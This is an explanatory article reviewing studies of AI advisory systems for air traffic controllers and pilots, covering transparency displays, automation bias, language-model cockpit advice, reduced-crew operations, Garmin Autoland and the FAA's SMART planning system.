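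The researchers varied the conformance and transparency of the AI's advice. Conformance is how closely an AI's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. A "personal" advisory imitated the individual controller, a "group" advisory imitated the controllers as a whole, and an "optimised" advisory was designed for safe separation with little deviation from the planned route, regardless of their habits. Transparency had three levels. At the lowest, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a solution space diagram, and the highest added a sentence that included the software's target distance between the two aircraft.

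Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, which gave the researchers examples to imitate. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a simulated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever it detected a conflict. They faced each of two conflicts nine times, once for each combination of conformance and transparency. They could accept the turn, alter it slightly, reverse its direction or change altitude instead. In Sweden, they could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. The simulator then paused while they rated the advice.

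Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. If anything, the ratings and acceptance tended to fall as the display showed more. With only 32 people, the study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The design may also have hidden an effect, because a diagram adds less when someone sees the same conflict for the sixth time.

Conformance did matter, but differently at each site and even in each conflict.

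| Site and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | How controllers rated their agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised above personal and group |
| Italy, second | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference; ratings depended on the display |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group above optimised |

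This is partly because "optimised" meant something different in each country. The Italian version proposed a small turn about 20 seconds into the exercise and left a fairly tight gap. The Swedish version's proposal came after more than a minute and a half and left a much wider gap. Comparing the sites therefore mixes differences between the controllers with differences between the versions.

The personal advice was also less tailored to each controller than its name suggests. The group model was a neural network trained on 720 recorded solutions for the Italian trial and on 1,296 from both countries for the Swedish trial. The researchers wanted to train a similar network for each controller but had too little data, so they built the personal models by hand from patterns in the six solutions each controller had given to the same repeated conflict. A few controllers solved it the same way every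 time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, so it was unclear what a faithful imitation would be.

An earlier project, MUFASA, which Westin and colleagues summarise, ran a cleaner test by giving sixteen controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. The controllers accepted these more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Together, the two projects make it likely that controllers prefer advice that resembles their own solutions, although MAHALO suggests that a system will have trouble learning what those solutions are.

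### Why lower acceptance can be a good result

The fullest display in MAHALO told controllers how far apart the software wanted the aircraft to be. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles and reads that the advice aims for 10.5 has a reason to adjust it, while one who sees only a heading line might accept the same turn without noticing the difference. The explanation may have made controllers less willing to accept the advice, contrary to what developers hope, but that doesn't necessarily mean transparency failed.

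Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In the second Swedish conflict, with the fullest display, controllers in the closer half changed the separation by a median of about 1 mile, and those in the other half by about 3.2 miles. In the second Italian conflict, the figures were zero and 2.6 miles. When the display revealed more, the closer half generally responded as favourably or more favourably, while the other half tended to respond less favourably.

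This fits the explanation, but the groups had only seven or nine people each. With seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and conflict, the researchers could make 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance alone. They report 11 significant results, one of which ran in the opposite direction. The overall pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance.

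If a display helps people understand advice, they should accept more of the good advice and less of the bad, so the overall acceptance rate could rise or fall. A rise would be welcome if the system is nearly always right, but alarming if it is often wrong. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people make an informed decision about whether a solution suits the situation, and that people who understand a solution better won't necessarily agree with it more.

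However, MAHALO does not show that its displays helped anyone catch an error. The optimised advice was a different way of keeping the aircraft apart, and no advisory was deliberately unsafe. The trial measured whether controllers noticed a solution they didn't prefer, and they may need different information to notice one that is wrong.

### ARTIMATION and the heat maps

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared a bare solution with the heat map and the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues recruited 21 people at a French training centre. According to the paper's methods, 11 were experts, mostly instructors, and 10 were students near the end of their training (the abstract reverses the two numbers). The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that keeps and recombines the best of many candidate solutions and does not learn from past traffic.

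For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would use themselves and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also recorded their brain activity.

Participants found the bare solution, which the project called the "black box", significantly more acceptable than either of the displays that explained more. All 11 experts said they preferred it. They found it clear and familiar, and it let them decide faster. Students were more open to the heat map, but six of the ten still chose the black box as the tool they would like to use in future. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

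In interviews, experts said they compared each proposal with a solution they already had in mind, so an explanation gave them more to read and compare. They also noticed that the algorithm tended to intervene with fewer aircraft, whereas they might spread the changes over several to avoid penalising one flight too heavily. Some participants, mainly students, began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one. Others warned that once controllers trusted such a tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking them. Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training, in planning and after the event, but not for decisions under severe time pressure.

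A second paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, January 2026), reanalysed data from the same 21 people and seemed to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It reported that heat maps reduced workload and made both experts and students more willing to use the system. The reanalysis left out the storyboard and used one scored exercise for each display.

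The result for willingness is particularly hard to accept. Cartocci and colleagues combined answers to two questions, whether participants liked the interface and whether they would like to use it in future. Hurter and colleagues had combined the same two questions and found the black box more acceptable. Cartocci and colleagues' finding only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and according to their paper's summary of the interviews, the experts preferred the black box. Until someone repeats the experiment with new participants, there is no good reason to believe that heat maps make controllers keener on AI.

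The workload finding (p = 0.034) was based on the ratio of slow "theta" brain waves at the front of the head to "alpha" waves further back, which tends to rise with mental effort. A lower ratio may mean that the heat map made the solution easier to understand, or that people were checking it less. Data on speed, accuracy and error rates would help decide between these explanations, but Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had none.

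Expertise had a clearer effect. Students expected the tools to improve their work much more than experts did, whichever display they saw. Younger controllers may be more open to new software, or they may have less confidence in their own solutions. If lower confidence is the reason, the tools appeal most to the people who would have the most trouble judging the advice.

### Finding faults in the Bluebird agents

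Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air navigation service provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, came closer to testing whether explanations reveal mistakes. In a series of evaluation sessions, Procter and colleagues had controllers comment aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both displays highlighted relevant traffic and listed recent clearances, and Falcon's display also drew its plans.

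Controllers used these displays to find fault with both the agents' reasoning and their actions. Hawk, for example, had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and would take five minutes to gain a mile, so the marked aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". Without the highlighting, they would have seen that the agent was overcautious but might not have known why.

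In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have let resume its own navigation. The controllers could see this was wrong, but the display did not help them work out the cause. They appreciated Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret".

Seeing the agents' reasoning did not necessarily make the controllers trust them. The controllers became more negative about an agent when it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, which is a sign of calibrated trust if the agent really is weak in those situations. An agent could also be safe and easy to understand but still fall short of the controllers' professional standards.

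These sessions are better evidence about detecting errors than another trust questionnaire would be, because the faults were real and the controllers gave specific reasons. But Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and do not report how many faults the controllers missed. No comparison group watched the same traffic without the extra information. The controllers' whole task was also to watch and criticise the agents, and someone who is talking to pilots and coordinating with the next sector as well will have less attention for spotting faults.

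### Which studies tested wrong advice?

Borst and colleagues asked 16 people to supervise conventional automation that proposed solutions to conflicts in simulated traffic. The researchers planted faults in the position data, so that some aircraft appeared in one place on the radar and in another in the automation's data. This can happen when an aircraft's own position broadcasts arrive late, and field studies had found errors of up to 7.5 miles.

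On a solution space diagram, such an error shifts a triangle and can open a gap that looks safe but isn't, and the automation may then direct an aircraft into it. An attentive supervisor can notice that the triangle no longer points towards the aircraft on the radar, but this is difficult when many triangles overlap, and beyond about 50 miles even a 7.5-mile error is too small to see. The researchers therefore let participants use the mouse to link a triangle with its aircraft.

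In complex traffic, this significantly improved how well participants detected and diagnosed the faults. It also made them more inclined to take over from the automation, whether or not there was a fault. An air navigation service provider that wants controllers to stay involved might accept that, but it removes much of the benefit of the advice.

| Study | Source of the advice | Did participants face planted errors? | Main measures |
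|---|---|---|---|
| Borst and colleagues | Conventional automation | Yes, faulty position data | Detecting and diagnosing faults |
| Westin and colleagues (MAHALO) | Machine learning and hand-built personal models | No | Acceptance, changes to the advice, ratings, workload, response time |
| Hurter and colleagues (ARTIMATION) | Optimisation | No | Understanding, liking, trust, brain activity |
| Cartocci and colleagues (same participants) | Optimisation | No | Willingness to use, workload from brain activity |
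| Procter and colleagues (Bluebird) | Rules (Hawk) and optimisation (Falcon) | No, but they found real faults | Spoken comments |

Only one experiment in the table planted errors and measured whether people caught them, and it used conventional automation. Its result should also apply to machine learning when the error comes from bad input data, because a displaced triangle looks the same whatever software produces the advice. The result is less certain to apply when a network has correct data but produces wrong advice.

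### When a good explanation supports a bad answer

People may assume that advice is sound simply because it comes with an explanation. If so, explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong advice, and a fluent or attractive explanation could do more harm than an instruction given without one.

The best recent evidence on whether explanations help people judge AI advice comes from outside aviation. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the trials. A response counted as appropriate if the participant followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. The richest display, which added explanations and separate advice for each type of input, seemed to help. Participants responded appropriately on 66.9% of trials with this display, compared with 61.8% when they saw only the overall advice.

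But the displays changed how often people followed the advice, and did not make them better at telling when it was wrong. The AI was right three times out of four, so anyone who followed it more often would score better. Following 10% more of all the advice, right and wrong, gains 7.5 percentage points from the correct advice and loses 2.5 from the wrong advice. The net gain of 5 points is about the size of the improvement. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, well above the average for any of the displays.

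Across the whole experiment, participants overrode 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They were only slightly able to tell the two apart, and they followed most of the wrong advice.

The same arithmetic is more worrying in aviation, where errors should be much rarer. In a hypothetical example, a system gives 1,000 advisories, of which 10 are wrong. Without explanations, controllers follow 80% of the correct advisories and 50% of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they follow 90% and 70%. The share of appropriate responses rises from about 80% to 89%, but controllers also follow seven wrong advisories instead of five. Following wrong advice can make two aircraft lose separation, while overriding correct advice may only take the controller some extra time, because most conflicts have several safe solutions. A useful trial therefore has to report the two kinds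 of mistake separately.

One proposal is to show the system's limits and its confidence along with its reasons. For instance, a plain statement that the software has no weather data could help controllers during a storm. A confidence figure is harder to get right. None of the air traffic trials described here tested one, and a neural network can report high confidence in a wrong answer when conditions differ from its training data. Checking a figure of 99.9% also takes a long time, because 10,000 advisories would contain only about ten errors if the figure were correct.

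An explanation can repeat an error in the advice. The Alicante assistant explains an aircraft's place in the queue by giving its predicted runway time. If the learned model predicts the landing time badly, the explanation contains the same error, but it still helps a controller who compares it with the aircraft's position and speed on the radar. Where explanations helped in the other studies, people made similar checks. Controllers compared Hawk's warning about an aircraft catching up with the actual speeds, and Borst's participants compared the triangles with the radar. Explanations seem most useful for catching errors when they give the operator something specific to check against independent information in a few seconds.

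A second approach is to explain selectively. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked controllers about 11 operational goals. Controllers clearly needed explanations when they wanted to document a decision, and were less likely to seek them when the advice matched their own plan. Cartocci and colleagues, summarising that study, add that explanations are particularly valuable when controllers disagree with the advice. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, reached a similar design for CODA, an assistant that takes over some non-critical tasks when demand is high. CODA gives short reasons, shows who currently has each task, and lets the controller approve or veto its actions. The paper covers the design and workshops with expert controllers,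 but does not measure whether the reasons help anyone catch a mistake.

Selective explanation saves time, but a controller who agrees with the advice will not ask for reasons, and may agree because both the controller and the software have missed the same thing. Explanations on request have the same weakness, since people have to suspect a problem before they click. A designer could partly address this by having the software show a reason when its inputs conflict or fall outside its usual conditions, whether or not the controller has objected.

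The remaining option is to make the advice resemble what operators would do anyway. Controllers would then spend less time on harmless differences, and a strange proposal would stand out. However, MUFASA and MAHALO measured whether controllers liked and accepted such advice, and familiar advice may also get less scrutiny. A system that copies a controller's habits too closely will also copy the bad ones, and it cannot offer much of a second opinion. Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the software optimises the solution but each controller sets preferences, such as the separation to aim for. This would remove the disagreement that mattered most in their trials without trying to reproduce a person's judgement from six examples.

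Time pressure and persuasion matter less in investigations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a planning agent that chooses from a ranked library of strategies. Its designers propose a replayable history that links each conflict to the strategy Mallard chose and the changes it made to the plan. An instructor can review a chain of conflicts and compare each choice with what an expert would have done. This works because Mallard plans in explicit steps that the software can record. A neural network's log can preserve the inputs, the output and any explanation shown on screen, but no such chain of steps.

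## What happens when AI assists pilots?

Cockpit assistants can save pilots time, mostly by collecting information that a crew would otherwise gather from several places. They can also lead pilots to overlook something the software has left out. Most trials so far have put one pilot alone in a simulator, partly because many developers are designing for smaller crews.

### From sensors to a suggestion

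A cockpit assistant starts with data about the aircraft, such as its speed, height, fuel and engine readings, and often adds weather reports and airport details. Some assistants also collect data about the pilot, using an eye tracker or sensors for heart rate or brain activity.

The software then compares these readings with their expected values. HARVIS, one of the prototypes that Causse and colleagues reviewed, checks an approach against tolerances based on expert pilots' knowledge. If the speed or descent path strays too far, an on-screen message suggests a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

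Diagnosing a pilot's state is harder. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a machine-learning system that told startle from surprise with a mean accuracy of up to 85.7%. At that rate, it would misclassify about one event in seven.

Some assistants check whether pilots are monitoring their instruments. FETA, another prototype in the review, compares a pilot's gaze with patterns recorded from 16 experienced airline pilots and gives a spoken alert, such as "check speed", when the pilot has gone too long without looking at an instrument. Five pilots who tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator looked at the neglected instruments more, but in easy scenarios it slightly increased their workload and speed errors. Other researchers later added flight data so that alerts depended on whether the lapse mattered, which greatly reduced unnecessary alerts.

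Other assistants find the right checklist. Hickman (2026) describes one that Stanford engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried in a simulator and a Learjet 25, and compares it to an advanced "Ctrl + F" for emergencies. A few can also take actions themselves. On a demonstration flight reported by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, the Merlin Pilot system listened to a mock controller, replied by radio and turned the aircraft once the test pilot said "Authorize".

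### What pilots did with the prototypes

The clearest benefits so far are in go-around decisions, which are easier to score than most because airlines set limits for a stable approach. Seven professional pilots made more accurate and timely go-around decisions with the HARVIS assistant than without it, although their workload did not fall significantly. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assistant with several airline pilots in a simulator in Munich and also found that it improved compliance with go-around rules.

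HAIKU, a European research project, built two cockpit assistants. The first, FOCUS, is for a lone pilot who has just been startled. It brightens and dims the cockpit lighting in a ten-second cycle to pace the pilot's breathing, and draws attention to information the pilot may have missed. According to *FOCUS*, the paper on the prototype, five professional pilots tried it in two startling scenarios in an A320 simulator and considered it a valuable addition. The evaluation was qualitative, so it does not show whether they recovered faster with it. Startle usually passes within about two of these breaths, so the lighting may help more with the stress that follows.

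Training pilots to manage startle without AI is a cheaper alternative. In an experiment published by EASA, forty airline pilots learned a technique for doing this and became more effective on key behaviours. A convincing trial of FOCUS would have to compare it with such training.

HAIKU's second assistant, COMBI, helps a crew choose a new route or airport. The pilot ranks three goals (passenger comfort, airline profit and low mental effort for the crew), and the software proposes routes that fit the ranking and must meet fixed safety and fuel requirements. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed six airline pilots mock-ups of three versions of COMBI, using a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather.

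The version at EASA's Level 1B offered three routes. The Level 2A version offered only one when the threat was minor, and the Level 2B version offered two with different trade-offs. Pilots decided fastest at Level 2A, but the researchers suspect that some accepted the route simply because it was offered. They rated the Level 1B version the most useful. Only six people took part, talking through a mock-up, so the evidence is weak at best, but it suggests that a quick decision can mean the pilot considered few alternatives.

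A larger study tested AIR-DA, the airborne assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in the European project JARVIS. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator in September and October 2025. AIR-DA followed their radio exchanges with ground controllers to help with clearances during taxi and take-off, supported their decisions in cruise, and helped them prepare for arrival. Each pilot faced three situations twice, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and assessed workload, situation awareness and trust.

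The AIR-DA study announced by DLR (2025) has a better design than most because it compares each pilot with themselves. Its weakness is that pilots are less surprised by a situation the second time, so the order matters. DLR announced the study before analysing the data, so the announcement contains no results.

Flight tests are even rarer. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that DARWIN, a related European project, tested an AI-based "digital co-pilot" in simulated emergencies on four flights in a four-seat light aircraft.

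### Diverting from Hamburg

The best evidence on how advice changes a pilot's search comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), in which 32 professional pilots were given a tablet assistant in a simulated A320. The assistant scored each airport by adding up points for criteria such as fuel and runway conditions, using weights the researchers had set by hand, so it did not learn from data.

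In one scenario, a flight from Egypt is about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport. Many airlines train pilots to make decisions in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, a pause, then decision, execution and check.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the assistant's main benefit was a table showing the weather, runway, flying time and remaining fuel for every nearby airport. Some crews now fill in such a table by hand, and one pilot said that working everything out could take half an hour. The basic version of the assistant, which had no AI features, also had the table.

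The software ranks Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections for the passengers. Berlin is also suitable, but its runway is slightly wet, so the software marks it in red and does not recommend it.

The problem appears when the pilot considers the risks, because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and many will choose Hanover. In the real closure that inspired the scenario, Hanover filled up. The software had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the data in the table.

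Each pilot used one of four versions throughout. The table below shows how many chose Hanover without considering the traffic, and how much time each version saved in a different scenario, an engine failure after leaving Geneva.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Time saved after engine failure, compared with basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations in an emergency | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
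| Coloured hints throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints throughout, recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

In the Hamburg scenario, no version saved significant time. The pilots were under no time pressure and made detailed comparisons with every version. The advice therefore did the most harm in a scenario where pilots had plenty of time to question it.

All eight pilots in the recommendations group also considered airports they had thought of themselves, but the recommendations seem to have made them examine Hanover less carefully. The two who thought of the traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and reasoned independently.

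The software still influenced pilots when it showed hints without a recommendation. Half of these pilots also chose Hanover, and the red marks seem to be part of the reason. Pilots with the basic table ignored Berlin's wet runway or dismissed it in a few words, while several who saw it in red found the colour hard to disregard, even though they considered the runway safe.

With eight pilots per group, only the difference between the basic table and recommendations alone was statistically significant (p = 0.02, in a one-sided test for an increase). The harm might also be smaller on a real flight, because a controller would probably tell the crew that Hanover was filling up, though they would still lose some time and fuel. The pilots in the study also worked alone, without a colleague who might have asked where the other Hamburg flights were going.

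Several pilots suggested that the software should hold back its recommendation until they had decided for themselves. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a favourite airport so that the first officer will speak freely. The combined version came closest to working this way. In a third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca as a precaution. The recommendation confirmed their plan, and they decided about 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only recommendations, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

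### Language models in the cockpit

A language model can answer questions that no designer anticipated, which makes it attractive in an emergency. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a typical design. The software combines live data from a flight simulator with weather data, retrieves passages from the aircraft's manuals and from regulations, and has the model write a recommendation based on them. Even when the software retrieves the right passage, the model's recommendation may not follow it.

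*A Pilot Study*, presented by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues in 2025, showed how this can go wrong. The researchers recreated the conditions of two mountain accidents at Telluride, Colorado, for 23 volunteer pilots. Each volunteer flew a heavily loaded, single-engined Beech G36 in 39°C heat, in air as thin as it normally is at 14,000 feet. The wind favoured a runway that slopes uphill towards a box canyon.

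On the first flight, the engine did not reach full power, and the only way to pass was to abandon the take-off. On the second, the engine worked, and the pilot had to climb to 14,500 feet. This required taking off with the flaps up, contrary to what most pilots learn in training aircraft.

One group had LISA, an agent that combines hand-written rules with machine learning and draws on past accident reports. It gives short warnings without being asked. The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a general language model that answered typed or spoken questions and had access to the aircraft's manual and other flying material.

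All 11 pilots in the control group failed the first flight, while 80% of the LISA group passed. On the second flight, every pilot with LISA reached 14,500 feet, but only four of the 11 in the control group did. Nine of the 11 had stopped using the language model by then. The other two crashed after it gave them wrong advice about the flaps, reinforcing a mistake most pilots were already inclined to make.

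The difference between the groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the study's design makes it hard to say what caused it. No group flew without an assistant. LISA was specialised and gave warnings unprompted, while the language model was general and responded only to questions, which pilots have little time to ask during take-off. The researchers also tested their own system on the kind of accident it had been built to recognise. They did not test what happens when LISA gives a wrong warning, or when it fails to warn pilots who have come to depend on it.

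The paper's abstract claims that the language model "led directly to two crashes", but its results section says only that the advice contributed. The crash figures alone cannot show how far the advice was to blame, because five of the nine pilots who ignored the model on the second flight also crashed. At that rate, two pilots chosen at random would have about a three in ten chance of both crashing. The advice itself is better evidence, because it was wrong, affected the aircraft's performance and reassured pilots who might otherwise have checked.

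The volunteers were mostly private pilots using a desktop simulator without an autopilot, so the result is weak evidence about airline crews. It does show that a timely, correct warning can prevent a crash, and that a language model gave dangerous advice even with access to the manual.

Claude 3 Opus is now an old model, but language-model agents still make the kind of mistake it made in its flap advice. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and judges them against the handbook for the specific aircraft. Like Claude 3 Opus, the agents applied general knowledge where the aircraft had its own requirements. They also left out steps when they repeated a task.

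Language models may be easier to use safely before take-off, when a pilot has time to check the answer. Causse and colleagues describe AdaptiveCoPilot, which uses a language model to guide pilots through preflight procedures and adjusts the guidance to their measured workload. In a virtual-reality cockpit, eight licensed pilots completed tasks faster with AdaptiveCoPilot.

### What a second pilot contributes

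European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. The proposal is meant to reduce the number of extra pilots that long-haul flights often carry so that the crew can take turns resting.

The Dutch and German aerospace centres studied this idea for EASA through literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the findings. The solo period in the simulator experiments lasted 150 minutes. On two-pilot flights, one pilot can already rest in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes.

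The second pilot's most important job is cross-checking. In one scenario with a medical emergency, a lone pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through FOR-DEC together. This was a single error, but software would have trouble catching it because the choice depended on something outside its data, which is also why the Hamburg assistant missed the traffic. A computer can more easily check predictable tasks, such as a fuel calculation.

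A second pilot also shares the work. Normally one pilot flies while the other monitors and handles the radio, but a lone pilot has to do all three. Waking the other pilot does not bring immediate help, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner covers about 280 nautical miles in that time. Pilots who called their colleague early in a developing medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited.

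In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a solo period had just ended early. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how well crews handle a fire that starts while one pilot is still resting.

Finally, the second pilot can take over if the first becomes incapacitated. People don't always notice a subtle problem quickly. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and a minute and a half on average, to realise that a colleague was impaired. But Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. DARWIN has successfully tested a detector for "obvious" incapacitation, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, but a confused pilot who is still pressing buttons is harder to detect. A member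 of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, although that might be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Flying alone may make a pilot less fit to fly. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The solo period is also longer than healthy pilots usually go between toilet breaks, which is a little over two hours on average.

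### The dispute over smaller crews

Rutten and colleagues concluded that a level of safety equivalent to normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that solo cruising is unsafe. The researchers lacked details from manufacturers about the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. It is still reasonable to expect the companies that want the change to prove that it is safe.

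AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the technology includes automatic safety backups and systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and recognise security threats.

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better equipment, procedures and training can make up for the absence of a second pilot. Some see having one pilot at the controls during cruise as a step towards flying the whole route with one pilot. CORDIS describes JARVIS's AIR-DA as "an enabler for reduced crew operations and single pilot operations". AFM.aero expects Airbus to continue its research despite EASA's pause (*European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, 2025).

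Pilot unions want automation to support two pilots. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ICAO that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, and questioned whether anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The European Cockpit Association welcomed the study's conclusion as clear, FLYER magazine reported.

Manufacturers and unions disagree mainly about whether a lone pilot with an AI assistant could ever be as safe as two pilots. Both have interests at stake, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that are cheaper to operate and unions want to protect jobs. The evidence supports the unions about today's cockpits but cannot settle what future ones might do. Having two pilots does not guarantee safety, as Air France 447 showed. But trials that find an assistant helpful to a lone pilot do not show that the pilot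 and assistant together are as safe as two pilots, which is the standard EASA is asking about.

### When a King Air landed itself

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 made the first in-service emergency landing using Garmin's Autoland, a conventional automation system that can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot.

AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that two pilots were repositioning the aircraft from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. The cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The operator's chief executive said in a statement published by King Air Magazine that the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically when the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

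Garmin Autoland activated automatically, but neither pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the pilots deliberately left the system in control, a decision the operator called a "conservative judgment".

That choice looks sensible. Lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the person noticing, so pilots who have just lost cabin pressure have good reason to doubt their own fitness to fly. The two of them could also monitor Autoland. Still, one successful landing is little evidence of how reliable the system is, or of whether the crew would have done worse by hand.

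The radio messages were less successful. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" and gave the time and runway for its landing, but ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Controllers therefore received a precise and useful landing plan but were wrongly told that the pilot could not fly.

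## What happens when AI assists air traffic controllers?

AI already helps US officials plan traffic hours or weeks ahead, but people still decide how to keep individual aircraft apart. Planning tools can save time and fuel, although a bad plan may give a controller more traffic than they can handle. Software that chooses clearances is still experimental. In a test based on a course for trainee controllers, one such program kept simulated aircraft apart but relied too heavily on everything going to plan.

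### Planning traffic and separating aircraft

A traffic planner decides how many flights should use an airport, a route or a block of airspace over the next few hours or days. The planner makes small changes, such as moving a departure by ten minutes or sending a flight around the other side of a storm. A mistake usually wastes time and fuel, and the planner can often correct it before the aircraft takes off.

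Controllers work minutes ahead to keep aircraft separated, but sometimes they have only seconds to act, which is too late for a planning tool to help. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, the tower controllers saw warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to notify both aircraft, but could not prevent it.

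Controllers and publicity for planning software use the word "conflict" differently, which causes some confusion. To a controller, a conflict is a pair of aircraft that will pass too close to each other. In the publicity, it usually means that too many flights need the same runway or airspace at the same time.

Controllers also tend to learn about their mistakes sooner than planners do. A controller who turns an aircraft can see within minutes whether the turn worked, but a planner who sends too many flights through a distant sector may hear about it much later, if at all, because somebody else has to deal with the result.

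### What SMART predicts and who acts on it

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) is a planning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using in September 2026. It compares airline schedules with weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace, predicts where demand will exceed capacity, and recommends different routes or departure times. The FAA calls this AI in its fact sheet of the same name, but doesn't specify how much is machine learning and how much is optimisation or conventional calculation.

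Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has given an example, quoted by Futurism, in which the software detects a problem 45 days ahead and officials move some flights by five to ten minutes. A forecast that early has to be based mainly on schedules and normal capacity, since nobody knows where the storms will be. SMART updates its forecasts as conditions change, so later ones can use actual weather and staffing.

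Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

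Three groups can therefore stop a bad recommendation, which is more protection than most cockpit assistants offer. That protection is weaker if each group assumes the previous one has checked the forecast. Local managers probably know the most about their own airspace but the least about how the software reached its recommendation.

Press accounts differ on who decides whether to follow the AI's recommendations. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers themselves can follow or ignore them. This matters because a controller who is already talking to a dozen aircraft doesn't have the ten minutes a manager could take to compare a proposal with the staff roster.

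### Five months from contract to national expansion

The FAA introduced SMART quickly. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026 an agency adviser described a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, and said that key details of what the software would do still needed defining. Six days later, the FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence, which already supplied planning software to airlines. FedScoop puts the contract at nearly $876 million over 12 years.

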